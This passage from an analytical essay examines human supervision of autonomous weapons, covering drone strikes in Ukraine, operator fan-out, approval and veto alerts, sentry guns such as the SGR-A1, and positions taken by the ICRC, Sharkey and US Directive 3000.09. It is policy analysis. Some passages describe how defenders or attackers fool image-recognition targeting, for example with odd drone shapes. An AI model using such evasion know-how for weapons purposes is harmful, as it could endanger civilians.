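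From this they conclude that the operators sent the drone to the gas station and that its software then selected the tanks. The missing antenna can't establish this. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one might follow a programmed route. The argument for autonomous selection therefore depends mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined. Meduza notes that the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so part of the case rests on its similarity to other drones. Secondary accounts disagree about whether those drones came from the same attack. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators examined modules from that attack, while Rzeczpospolita describes the drones that the reporters saw as coming from earlier ones. The point of impact doesn't confirm the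 intended target either, because the drone hit a wall.

Some of the coverage overstates this evidence. The Insider and Tom's Hardware report that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians through autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita, her statement depends on the findings being confirmed. Even if they are, the strike was not the first lethal use of an autonomous drone in this war, since Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024.

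Whether humans kept control after launch depends less on the disputed code. If the drone had no antenna, its operators lost all four powers when they launched it, whether it chose the tanks or followed a fixed route to them. Someone watching live video might have noticed the wall or the people sheltering below it and turned the drone away, although operators who had sent it to attack a gas station might not have wanted to.

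Removing the link also makes drones harder to detect and jam. Beskrestnov warned that drone detectors no longer protect people, because common detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its operator. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, likewise reported that the new drones might evade early warning. Because there is no link to jam, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have hung about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. An army that keeps the link for supervision loses these advantages.

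### How many weapons one person can supervise

A remote supervisor doesn't have to stand beside any particular weapon, so an army can assign her several. Ukraine has a strong reason to do this, because it is using more ground robots while its frontline units are short of soldiers. Its ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), although the vast majority were simple supply runs. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), from Censor.NET, reports that Ukraine had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots by late August. The Cipher Brief puts frontline units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength.

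Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can attend to "fan-out", and estimate it with a simple formula:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to check it, give it instructions and leave it in good order. If neglect time is 50 seconds and interaction time is 10 seconds, fan-out, the number of machines one operator can handle, is 50 ÷ 10 + 1, or six. After dealing with one machine, the operator has 50 seconds to deal with five others before returning to the first, which is the "+ 1" in the formula.

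Fan-out changes quickly with conditions. If link delay adds 2.5 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls from six to five. If rough ground means that a robot needs help after 20 seconds instead of 50, it falls from six to three. Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that operating a ground robot is considerably harder than flying a drone because there are many more obstacles. Obstacles both shorten neglect time and lengthen interactions. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 6 November 2026) reported an assault that Russian drones defeated. An assault with 28 robots requires 28 operators if each robot needs one full time, but only five if fan-out is six.

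Neglect time is much harder to set for a weapon than for a delivery robot, which at worst gets stuck. A gun can work correctly for an hour and then lock on to a helicopter while the officer is checking another gun. Suppose she checks six guns in turn for 10 seconds each, and one begins a mistaken five-second engagement at a random moment. The chance that she is looking at that gun during at least part of the engagement is 15 in 60, or 25 per cent. With forty guns it is 15 in 400, or less than 4 per cent, and each gun goes unwatched for six and a half minutes at a time. The formula also assumes that only one machine needs attention at a time. Mistakes are most likely during a large attack, which would set off many guns at once.

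Designers can let one supervisor handle more weapons by making the weapons more autonomous, which lengthens neglect time, or by giving her less to do at each check, which shortens interactions. Neither change helps her look at the right gun at the right moment, so designers add software that alerts her when a gun is about to fire or detects a problem. She can then go straight to that gun without checking the other thirty-nine, and the army can assign her far more weapons than she could watch in turn. But she sees a mistake in time only if the software alerts her to it.

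## Supervision through alerts

Under supervision through alerts, the supervisor normally does other work until the system alerts her. For example, an officer supervising forty guns may be filling in a maintenance form when one of them locks on to a helicopter carrying wounded soldiers. She learns of the attack when a tone sounds and a window opens on her screen. Her options then depend on the kind of alert and, above all, on what the gun will do if she doesn't answer.

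### Four kinds of alert

An approval request is an alert that requires the operator's consent before the gun fires. The gun sends one whenever a contact, meaning anything its radar tracks, matches a target profile. The operator sees the track, the software's classification and perhaps a camera image. Her power to intervene in a single attack is strongest here, because she can prevent the attack by ignoring the request. She can also change the gun's instructions or switch it off. Her monitoring is weaker than it seems, because she receives requests only for contacts that the software has already classed as targets. If the software misclassifies an attacking drone as a bird, she receives no request. A gun used this way isn't strictly an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on each attack, but a change of settings may make it one.

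The person who receives a request can sometimes do more than approve or refuse it. Sentry Tech, an Israeli gun turret that has guarded the border with Gaza, reportedly alerts an operator when it detects someone, and the operator then takes control of it. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the operator uses the turret's video and audio equipment to warn the person, and decides whether to fire based on their reaction.

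A veto window also comes before every attack, and the screen may look the same except for a countdown, but the gun attacks unless the officer stops it before the countdown ends. She can still stop an individual attack, but only if she is at the screen and decides in time. Operators of some loitering weapons, drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target, have a similar power, although they are already watching. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, they can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, and can then order the weapon to destroy itself, resume circling or, with some models, return to base.

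An exception alert comes only when the system detects uncertainty, a fault or a breach of its limits. The gun carries out ordinary attacks without telling the officer. When an alert comes, she sees the doubtful contact, or a message that rain has degraded the radar. She can intervene in individual attacks only when the software flags them. She can change the gun's instructions or stop it at any time, but without an alert she has no particular reason to. Exception alerts have no standard default action. The gun may hold its fire until she decides, or it may carry on. The ICRC describes a fail-safe of the first kind, which deactivates a system that malfunctions or meets an unknown environment.

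A notification only reports an event, for example that the gun has fired or is low on ammunition. The officer can't intervene in an attack that has already happened, so there is no default action to set, but she can change the gun's instructions or stop it before the next attack. Notifications also build up a record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), a general framework for human oversight of AI systems, distinguishes real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then adjust or redesign it. An officer who reads a month of notifications might find that one gun fires at flocks of birds every dawn. She can then have the software corrected, which may prevent later mistakes, such as hitting a helicopter, but can't undo earlier ones.

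### When nobody answers

If the officer is briefly away from her desk when the gun locks on to the helicopter, the outcome depends on the type of alert. With an approval request, the gun holds its fire because she has not approved the attack, but with a veto window it shoots the helicopter down because she has not stopped it. The tone, picture and track may be the same in both cases. A general who assures parliament that the system alerts a human before every attack has therefore left out whether it fires when nobody responds.

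The ICRC has proposed a guaranteed alert before every attack, with enough time for "human intervention or authorization". This wording does not settle whether the weapon should attack if the operator does not respond. An army could adopt the proposal with a veto window, in which case the weapon would attack unless the operator objected, or with an approval request, in which case it would attack only if the operator agreed. An operator may fail to respond because they are absent, the enemy has jammed the link or several alerts have arrived at once.

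Approval requests and veto windows also have opposite results when the officer is at her desk but can't decide. She may see a blurred shape and think it equally likely to be a drone or a helicopter. With an approval request, the weapon doesn't fire while she is undecided, but with a veto window, it fires when the countdown runs out.

Holding fire is the wrong default for some targets. If the contact is a rocket and nobody answers an approval request, the rocket lands on the base. An army can set different defaults for different targets, so that the gun engages rockets and mortar rounds unless the officer vetoes, but waits for her approval before engaging anything the size of an aircraft. This only helps if the software identifies the contact correctly. If it misclassifies a helicopter as a rocket, the gun will fire on the helicopter unless the officer vetoes.

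The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, shows that a weapon's default can be changed without changing much else. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, originally built it to detect, question, warn and shoot people by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM introduced separate modes with a human in, on and out of the loop. In the in-the-loop mode, an operator must enter a password and then fire manually. DODAAM says that all its customers at the time had chosen this mode. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the same gun as able to detect and fire at people autonomously at up to three kilometres. Both descriptions can be accurate, since customers can choose not to use the gun's autonomous capability.

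### The SGR-A1

The best-known dispute over a default action is about whether another South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, can fire without an operator's approval. Samsung Techwin developed the gun for the border with North Korea. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a stationary robot whose sensors can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile away at night. It can alert an operator when it finds someone, give spoken warnings, recognise gestures of surrender and fire a light machine gun at a range of up to 800 metres.

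Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, state that a soldier can fire the gun manually or the robot can fire it in a fully automatic mode. They cite no source alongside the claim. Velez-Green lists the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the BBC, NBC and The Atlantic among those who also describe an autonomous function, but he doesn't show that they reached this view independently, so their number may add little. His other evidence is a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, the leader of the Samsung team, that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot can decide. This is weak evidence, because an engineer might say the same thing to explain why he had built a gun that couldn't fire by itself.

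Samsung denied that the gun could fire by itself. It told Popular Science in 2007 that a person has to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman repeated that the robots "cannot automatically fire". The company says in TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* that a human in a remote bunker must make the decision to fire. Human Rights Watch (2012), which opposes autonomous weapons, describes the gun as firing if a human grants the command, and calls it only a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the gun can only alert an operator, and that each one needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

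Velez-Green concludes that outsiders can't be sure whether the gun has an autonomous mode. He adds that after so much bad press, neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to one if it existed. This weakens their denials as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the mode exists. Sources also disagree about the gun's service record. Velez-Green cites reports that several units were operating in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that South Korea never fielded the gun there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. They say the army tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017.

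It seems more likely that any operators used the gun with approval requests. It is still unclear whether its software also had an automatic mode. Looking at the gun wouldn't settle this, because both versions could have the same cameras, machine gun and bunker alarm. Someone would have to read the software or watch what the gun does when nobody answers. The answer could also change later. Experts cited by TribLive suggest that an operator could hack the robot so that it makes its own lethal decisions, and the ICRC warns that a software upgrade could be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

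Velez-Green favours letting such a gun fire without approval. South Korea has to defend a line 250 kilometres long, and he expects that waves of attackers would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot from several guns at once. A sniper might also escape while the operator gives consent. He concedes that a stop control could prevent further wrongful attacks but might not save the first victims, because the operator is unlikely to foresee the mistake. His answer to this risk is that no civilians live in the zone, so anyone who enters is presumably a combatant. But he says only that most North Korean refugees go around the zone through China, so some may still cross it. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, sentry guns detect people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. A refugee walking south at night would therefore set off the same alert as an infiltrator,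 and his life would depend on raising his hands in time or on an operator's veto.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Approval requests and veto windows require somebody to look at every attack beforehand. Exception alerts reduce this work by showing only the attacks that the software selects. To judge how well it selects them, engineers can use signal detection theory, which was developed partly for spotting aircraft on noisy radar screens. An alert about a real error is a hit, an error without an alert is a miss, and an alert about a correct classification is a false alarm. The software scores how doubtful each contact's classification is and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

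In an invented example, the base's guns class 1,000 contacts as targets over several months and are wrong about 10 of them. The exception alert catches 90 per cent of the errors, or 9 of the 10. It also goes off for 10 per cent of the 990 correct classifications, which adds 99 false alarms. The officer receives 108 alerts, 9 of which flag real errors, and a gun attacks one misclassified contact without warning her.

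If 1 per cent of a weapon's classifications are wrong, and a system flags 90 per cent of those errors but also 10 per cent of the correct classifications, 11 out of every 12 alerts are false. Errors are so rare that the correct classifications it flags far outnumber the errors it catches. An officer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

Her commander could set a stricter threshold, so that the system alerts her to 60 per cent of the errors and only 1 per cent of the correct classifications. She would get about 16 alerts, 6 of them for real errors, but the gun would make 4 wrong attacks without alerting her. The commander could instead require her to approve all 1,000 attacks. She would be alerted to every error, but answering the requests at 20 seconds each would take her more than five hours.

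| Invented example: 1,000 contacts, 10 of them errors | Alerts | Real errors among them | Errors without an alert | Time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception alert, 90% hits and 10% false alarms | 108 | 9 | 1 | 36 minutes |
| Exception alert, 60% hits and 1% false alarms | about 16 | 6 | 4 | about 5 minutes |
| Approval request for every attack | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 5 hours 33 minutes |

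Going from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches three more errors but raises 89 more false alarms. Each extra error caught therefore takes about ten minutes of the officer's time, spent on about 30 false alarms. Ten minutes spread over several months is worthwhile if it saves a helicopter. But contacts tend to come in bursts, and if 40 of them arrive in a two-minute attack, approval requests alone would create more than 13 minutes of work.

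Changing the threshold doesn't make the software any better at telling errors from correct classifications. Signal detection theory measures this ability with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. If the doubt scores of errors and of correct classifications form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. For the looser threshold it is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. For the stricter one it is 0.25 − (−2.33), or 2.58. The detector therefore separates errors from correct classifications almost equally well at both thresholds. Catching 90 per cent of errors with only 1 per cent false alarms would require a d′ of about 3.6, and so better sensors or software.

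Suppose, in the same example, that the officer answers none of the alerts, so the gun always takes its default action. With approval requests, the gun makes no wrong attacks, but it lets all 990 real threats through. With the looser exception alert and a gun that holds fire on doubtful contacts, there is one wrong attack and 99 threats get through. If the gun instead attacks without waiting for an answer, all ten wrong attacks go ahead, as they would without alerts.

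If the enemy does not adapt, holding fire on doubtful contacts may be a good compromise, since it gives up a tenth of the base's protection to prevent nine out of ten mistakes. But an enemy who learns what the software classifies as doubtful can build drones with odd shapes or fly them in odd ways, and the gun will then hold its fire on the drones that are most important to shoot down.

### Errors that raise no alert

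The one error that the looser threshold misses will tend to be one with a high confidence score from the software.

An alert that goes off only for borderline readings may miss mistakes made by software that follows simple rules. For example, a friendly aircraft's course and speed can clearly meet the Phalanx's criteria for a target, so the alert would not go off.

Image-recognition software produces a confidence score, but the score can mislead. Such software commonly divides 100 per cent among the categories it has learned. If those are drones, rockets and birds, it has to use them even when the camera shows a helicopter, and it might give 97 per cent to "drone". The score then measures how much more the picture resembles a drone than a rocket or a bird, not how likely the object is to be a drone. Designers can add a test for unfamiliar objects, but the test can miss an object that resembles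 a learned category, such as a distant helicopter that looks just like a drone.

A fault alert won't warn the supervisor that a weapon is about to hit the wrong target if the weapon is working properly. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently a weapon works as intended, from predictability, which includes knowing what effects it will have. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine, which can reliably explode whenever something heavy enough presses on it, although nobody knows in advance who that will be. A mine that explodes under a farmer has not malfunctioned. Similarly, a gun that shoots down a helicopter by mistake may have a working radar and computer and a well-aimed barrel. If the helicopter was in a sector where the gun was allowed to fire, at a time when it was allowed to fire, an alert for breaches of those limits wouldn't help either.

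To catch errors made with high confidence, the threshold would have to be lowered further, until it triggered alerts about contacts that the software classifies with near certainty. Nearly all contacts are in that group, so the officer would again have to answer close to 1,000 alerts.

The 90 per cent hit rate also applies only to errors like those in the tests. If the army starts flying a new type of medical helicopter that the software classifies as a drone with high confidence, the next ten errors may all be of this kind, and the alert may catch none of them.

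Gaube and colleagues distinguish two jobs that people often confuse in human oversight. In a handover, a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person finds inadequate behaviour in a system that is still running and decides whether to override it. Exception alerts suit handovers, since software can often detect that a sensor has failed or that a reading is out of range. They are much worse for error detection, because the alert depends on the same software that made the error. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. The officer is in that position if she is formally in charge of a gun that attacks the helicopter without alerting her.

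### What other safeguards can catch

Designers can add a second sensor and raise an alert whenever it disagrees with the first. A camera may show the helicopter's rotor when the radar track alone looks like a drone's. This can expose errors even when the first sensor's software assigns high confidence to them. Suppose, in the invented example, that the camera check flags 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct classifications, and that its failures are independent of the first alert's. Together the two alerts would miss one error in 50. Missed errors would fall from one in every 1,000 contacts to one in every 5,000, while false alarms would rise from 99 to about 117.

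How large this gain is depends on whether the causes of the errors are really unrelated. Fog can block the camera's view just when the radar is wrong, and two programs trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake. A second sensor also doesn't help when both sensors correctly detect something that the target profile should have excluded. For example, both the radar and the camera would detect a surrendering soldier as a person. To avoid such a mistake, the weapon needs a check designed for it. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms held high, and DODAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by the uniform. Each check covers only the case it was designed for. A wounded man who can't raise his arms, or a soldier whose coat hides his uniform, would still look like a target.

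An independent monitor is a separate program, preferably on a separate computer, that compares each intended attack with other information instead of identifying targets itself. For example, if a medical helicopter is due from the north at 14:10, the monitor might raise an alert when the gun prepares to fire along that route. The C-RAM system at US bases uses flight paths in a similar way when it calculates where it may fire. A monitor can also detect that a gun has begun forty attacks in a minute on a quiet night, or that its software has frozen. Because it doesn't use the gun's confidence score, it can catch a target that the gun has misclassified with high confidence. But it can catch only the errors that its information covers. If the helicopter's crew changed course without telling anyone, the monitor won't have the new route, and if it takes the helicopter's position from the gun's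 own radar, it will repeat that radar's errors. Like the gun, a monitor that only sends alerts also needs a default action in case the officer doesn't respond. If the monitor can block the attack until she responds, the gun won't fire on the helicopter while she is away from her desk.

Limits on area and time reduce the opportunities for error, but they don't detect errors or prevent those that happen within the limits. If seven of the ten misclassified contacts came from the north, closing the northern sector would have prevented seven mistaken attacks, however confident the software was and whether or not the officer was at her desk. But the weapon would not have engaged any rockets from the north either. Software can also check a position or time against a boundary far more easily than it can tell a helicopter from a drone.

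Some weapons depend almost entirely on limits. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles and attack one by itself. It has no mode in which it waits for approval, although an operator can choose to guide it with a laser. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the operator has to assess before launch whether friendly forces or civilians might be in the area, and program the missile accordingly. The missile can reportedly recognise buses, cars and buildings and reject them as targets. If it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, the remaining safeguard is the operator's estimate that no buses would be in the area.

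A base could combine all of these measures. The sector limits would prevent many errors, the monitor would catch some errors about known flights, and the camera would catch some of those that remain. The officer still could not see a mistake that passed every check, but a colleague standing beside the gun might see it by looking up.

### The three modes compared

For the officer and her gun, the modes of supervision differ as follows.

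| | Close visual supervision | Remote supervision | Supervision through alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sees the gun and its surroundings directly, but needs a console for tracks and classifications | Sees what the cameras capture and the link carries, with some delay | Sees mainly what sets off an alert |
| Change instructions | At a console, with good knowledge of local conditions | From a distance, but may not learn that a change is needed | Possible while the link or controls work, but often without a fresh reason |
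| Intervene in one attack | Possible if she can match what she sees to a track in time | Possible if her command arrives before the gun fires | Approval request: withhold consent. Veto window: act before the countdown ends. Exception alert: flagged attacks only, if the gun waits or time remains. Notification: too late |
| Stop the weapon | A wired switch works even under jamming | Jamming can block the command, unless the gun ceases fire when it loses the link | Needs a working control, and a reason to use it |
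| Source of her evidence | Her own eyes, plus the gun's sensors | Cameras and other sensors, through the link | What the software selects, usually from the gun's own sensors |
| Typical failure | The target is too far away, too fast or hidden by darkness | The picture is narrow or late, or the enemy jams the link | A confident error raises no alert, or nobody answers and the gun attacks by default |

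## Three views on whether alerts keep a human in control

Suppose the base's commander gives all forty guns a veto window and reports that a human is still in control. Some critics would deny this, because the guns choose the targets and the officer can only veto their choices. Others would say it depends on how long the window is and what the guns shoot at. The US government would focus more on what the commander decided before switching the guns on.

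Most people in this dispute write about approval and veto rather than alerts as such. Their arguments apply to supervision through alerts, but also to continuous watching, because someone who watches a gun continuously can approve or veto its attacks too. They say little about exception alerts, under which most attacks go ahead without any approval or veto.

### Why approval and veto may not be enough

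In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey rejects both approval requests and veto windows. He wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. His argument starts from a distinction in psychology between automatic and deliberative reasoning. Automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, is fast and takes little effort. Deliberative reasoning, which diplomats need when deciding on a treaty, is slower and takes attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it.

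Deciding whether a target is legitimate requires deliberation, but a person under time pressure falls back on automatic reasoning. Sharkey gives four reasons why this is dangerous. People reasoning automatically overlook ambiguity, so they treat a possible target as a definite one. They invent intentions, and may see farmers loading muck rakes onto a truck as fighters loading rifles. They tend to accept suggestions, including a computer's. They also neglect evidence that isn't in front of them, and may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy because they haven't noticed the wolf hunting his goats.

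Sharkey then ranks human control of weapons on five levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks the target, and the attack needs a person's approval.
4. Software picks the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software picks the target and attacks it with no human involvement.

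An approval request puts the officer at level 3, a veto window puts her at level 4, and a notification leaves her at level 5. With exception alerts, the gun attacks at level 5 whenever its software detects no problem, and operates at level 3 or 4 only if it raises an alert and waits for her.

Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal. He could accept level 2 if the person has time and quiet to deliberate, although he worries that people will simply choose the top target on a ranked list. He considers the other three levels unacceptable.

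He objects to level 3 because of automation bias. He concludes from an experiment with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles that once the computer has proposed a single answer, operators tend to trust it and stop looking for evidence against it. The officer sees a track labelled "drone", notices that its speed is about right for a drone, and authorises the attack without asking what else the object could be.

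Level 4 has the same problem and allows less time to overcome it. Sharkey cites the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq as an example. He also objects that a veto window reverses a presumption in international humanitarian law. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but with a veto window the attack goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it.

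Sharkey ends with five conditions for meaningful human control. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area when a specific attack begins, be able to notice and respond to changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in it, have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. An officer who is filling in a maintenance form when the alert tone sounds doesn't meet the first and third conditions. A longer countdown might give her time to meet them, but Sharkey doesn't suggest how long it would need to be.

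Sharkey's line between levels 2 and 3 is hard to defend in every case. An operator with ten minutes to examine one proposed target may well deliberate more than an operator with ten seconds to choose among five. If enough time and attention can make level 2 acceptable, it isn't obvious why they could never do the same for level 3. Sharkey could reply that a single suggestion biases people however long they have, whereas choosing among several forces them to compare, but experiments would be needed to test this.

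Whether approval helps also depends on what it replaces. Suppose the software wrongly picks ten targets, and a biased officer refuses four of them and approves six. Compared with a gun at level 5, which would attack all ten, her approval prevents four wrong attacks. But if the army would otherwise have worked at level 2, where she would have chosen only two of the ten, moving to approval requests causes four more wrong attacks. Sharkey's argument is strongest when an army uses approval to justify giving the software a job that people used to do, and weaker when the gun would otherwise fire without anyone's approval.

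### Alerts with conditions attached

Unlike Sharkey, the ICRC discussed alerts directly. In 2019 it suggested that guaranteeing an alert before every attack, with enough time to respond, "might" work, but it regards direct human control over selecting and attacking targets as more effective. When the weapon selects and attacks targets itself, the ICRC thinks supervision may be meaningful only if the operator has time, before the weapon fires, to choose and approve one of several options, take back control, or deactivate the weapon.

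Taken literally, the guarantee requires an alert before every attack, which rules out exception alerts. It also requires that there always be enough time, so the designers have to start from how much time a person needs and design the gun around that. They can make the gun detect targets earlier or wait longer before firing. If neither is possible, the gun must not attack.

The same report gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The ICRC describes supervision on the loop as no panacea and asks whether a person can take over safely when she has to. The driver of a self-driving car may get control back too late to brake. A pilot who switches from autopilot to manual control without knowing the state of the aircraft may cause a catastrophe. An officer who has just heard an alert is in much the same position. A guaranteed alert could give her time, but it would not by itself give her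 situational awareness or make her less inclined to trust the gun.

The ICRC therefore treats supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate as an absolute minimum. It doubts that, even with these safeguards, anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. Citing the 2019 report to show that a veto window is enough would leave out most of its argument.

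In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini try to specify when less control is acceptable. They object to a single rule for all weapons because a permissive rule would let a weapon search for targets in a town, while a strict one would ban guns that have long protected ships with little legal controversy. Both belong to ICRAC, so the disagreement over levels 3 and 4 exists within Sharkey's own organisation.

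Amoroso and Tamburrini work out what human control is for, and then ask how much of it each use of a weapon needs. In their view, control has to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction doesn't turn into an attack on civilians. It also has to make it possible to hold someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

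They keep Sharkey's levels with small changes. Their level 4 covers a weapon that selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can override it, but leaves out his reference to restricted time. By default, every weapon must operate at level 1 or 2. States can agree internationally on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control.

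| Use of the weapon, in Amoroso and Tamburrini's model | Control required |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception applies | Level 1 or 2: a person chooses the target |
| People chose the target during planning and know with reasonable certainty where it is | Level 3: a person confirms that nothing important has changed |
| The weapon attacks people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a desert | At least level 3: a person checks for anyone who is wounded or surrendering |
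| The weapon only defends occupied sites or vehicles against incoming shells, rockets and missiles | Level 4: a person supervises and can override |
| The weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm | Strong reason for level 1 or 2, because its behaviour is harder to predict |

Level 5 is never acceptable in this model. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the boundary with missiles that guide themselves after launch. If an operator orders a salvo to destroy one particular line of tanks, they count this as level 1 because the operator has chosen the targets, even though the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves. If the operator only marks out an area for a Brimstone missile to search, the missile picks the target, and they would not make an exception for it. They add that an earlier Brimstone, which could only work autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.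 In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a change that would let a person select the target with a laser.

Under the exception for planned targets, the operator's task is well suited to an alert. Suppose a commander studies an ammunition depot all morning and chooses it as a target at noon, and the weapon arrives at two o'clock and sends a picture with a request for approval. The operator has to check whether anything has changed, such as civilian lorries now parked outside, rather than decide from scratch whether the depot is a legitimate target. If she knows what the depot looked like at noon, this is much easier than judging an unfamiliar target.

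The exception for defensive guns is less secure. Amoroso and Tamburrini require a weapon to present information in a form its operators can understand and to explain what it is about to do. In a footnote they concede that a gun that has to respond in a split second may be unable to meet this requirement, and that people may be unable to follow some defensive functions at all. They suggest a special regime, perhaps with colours on the screen to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. But if nobody can follow the engagement, the power to override the gun can't prevent a particular mistake, and it is unclear how that power serves as a fail-safe. The gun may still be acceptable because it attacks only missiles and because someone decided when to switch it on. In that case people exercise most of their control before the engagement.

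They also leave open whether an officer who waits for alerts counts as supervising. The model allows level 4 here because the base's guns defend an occupied site. The definition of level 4 fits an officer watching one gun, but it may also fit an officer who is responsible for forty guns and has looked at none of them.

### Control before activation

On another view, people control an autonomous weapon mainly through decisions they make before they activate it. They decide what kinds of target it may attack, where and for how long, how thoroughly to test it, and which rules of engagement apply. Alerts are one of many measures that can help, and an army can do without them when the earlier decisions are good enough.

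The US government makes the most developed official case for this in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the experts' group. American officials argue that the aim is to make weapons carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. They distinguish judgement over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike has control of the weapon but exercises little or no judgement. Automation can support her judgement by taking over routine tasks and giving her more time to understand the situation.

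The American officials and Sharkey agree about the operator who approves by reflex, but they draw different conclusions. Sharkey wants people to do more of the choosing. The United States concludes that control of the weapon is the wrong standard, and that the amount of human involvement should depend on the weapon and the setting. It considers less involvement appropriate for Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

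Two of the United States' examples show how a decision made in advance could determine what a weapon attacks. In one, a commander confines the weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, all of which is a military objective, and uses it much as he would use artillery, without choosing each point of impact. In the other, the weapon responds only to a signal that civilian objects don't normally emit, such as an enemy radar signal. The United States thinks the weapon needs no understanding of the law in either case, because a person has applied the law in setting the weapon's limits.

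A further, less convincing example is a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns it to the pilot. It shows that taking control from a person can serve that person's intentions. But almost no pilot wants to fly into the ground, so the system doesn't have to infer what the pilot intends. Inferring an operator's intentions is much harder when a gun detects an unexpected helicopter.

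The United States does allow for circumstances that change after activation. For example, two sides may agree a ceasefire while a weapon is still searching, and the commander would then no longer intend it to attack an authorised target. US policy therefore requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the intended time frame. If it can't, it must end them or request further input from an operator. This request is an exception alert, and the weapon waits for the answer. But if the ceasefire starts ten minutes into a two-hour mission, the time limit won't trigger an alert until long after the ceasefire has begun, so someone has to send the weapon new instructions over a communications link.

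### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012, turns this approach into rules for the US armed forces. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't require a human to approve each attack. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that those who authorise or operate the weapons must still act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

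New kinds of autonomous weapon generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some supervised defences from this review. A gun qualifies if it targets only objects, not people, an operator supervises it, and it protects an installation or vehicle with people in it against attacks that leave little time to respond or are too numerous for the defences to handle. The 2023 version extends the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The base's gun would probably qualify.

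The directive defines supervision as the operator's ability to step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. An officer who shuts down a gun after its first mistaken burst might meet that definition, even though she could not have prevented the burst. The directive doesn't require an alert before each attack or set a minimum time for a veto, so it requires less than the guarantee the ICRC suggested.

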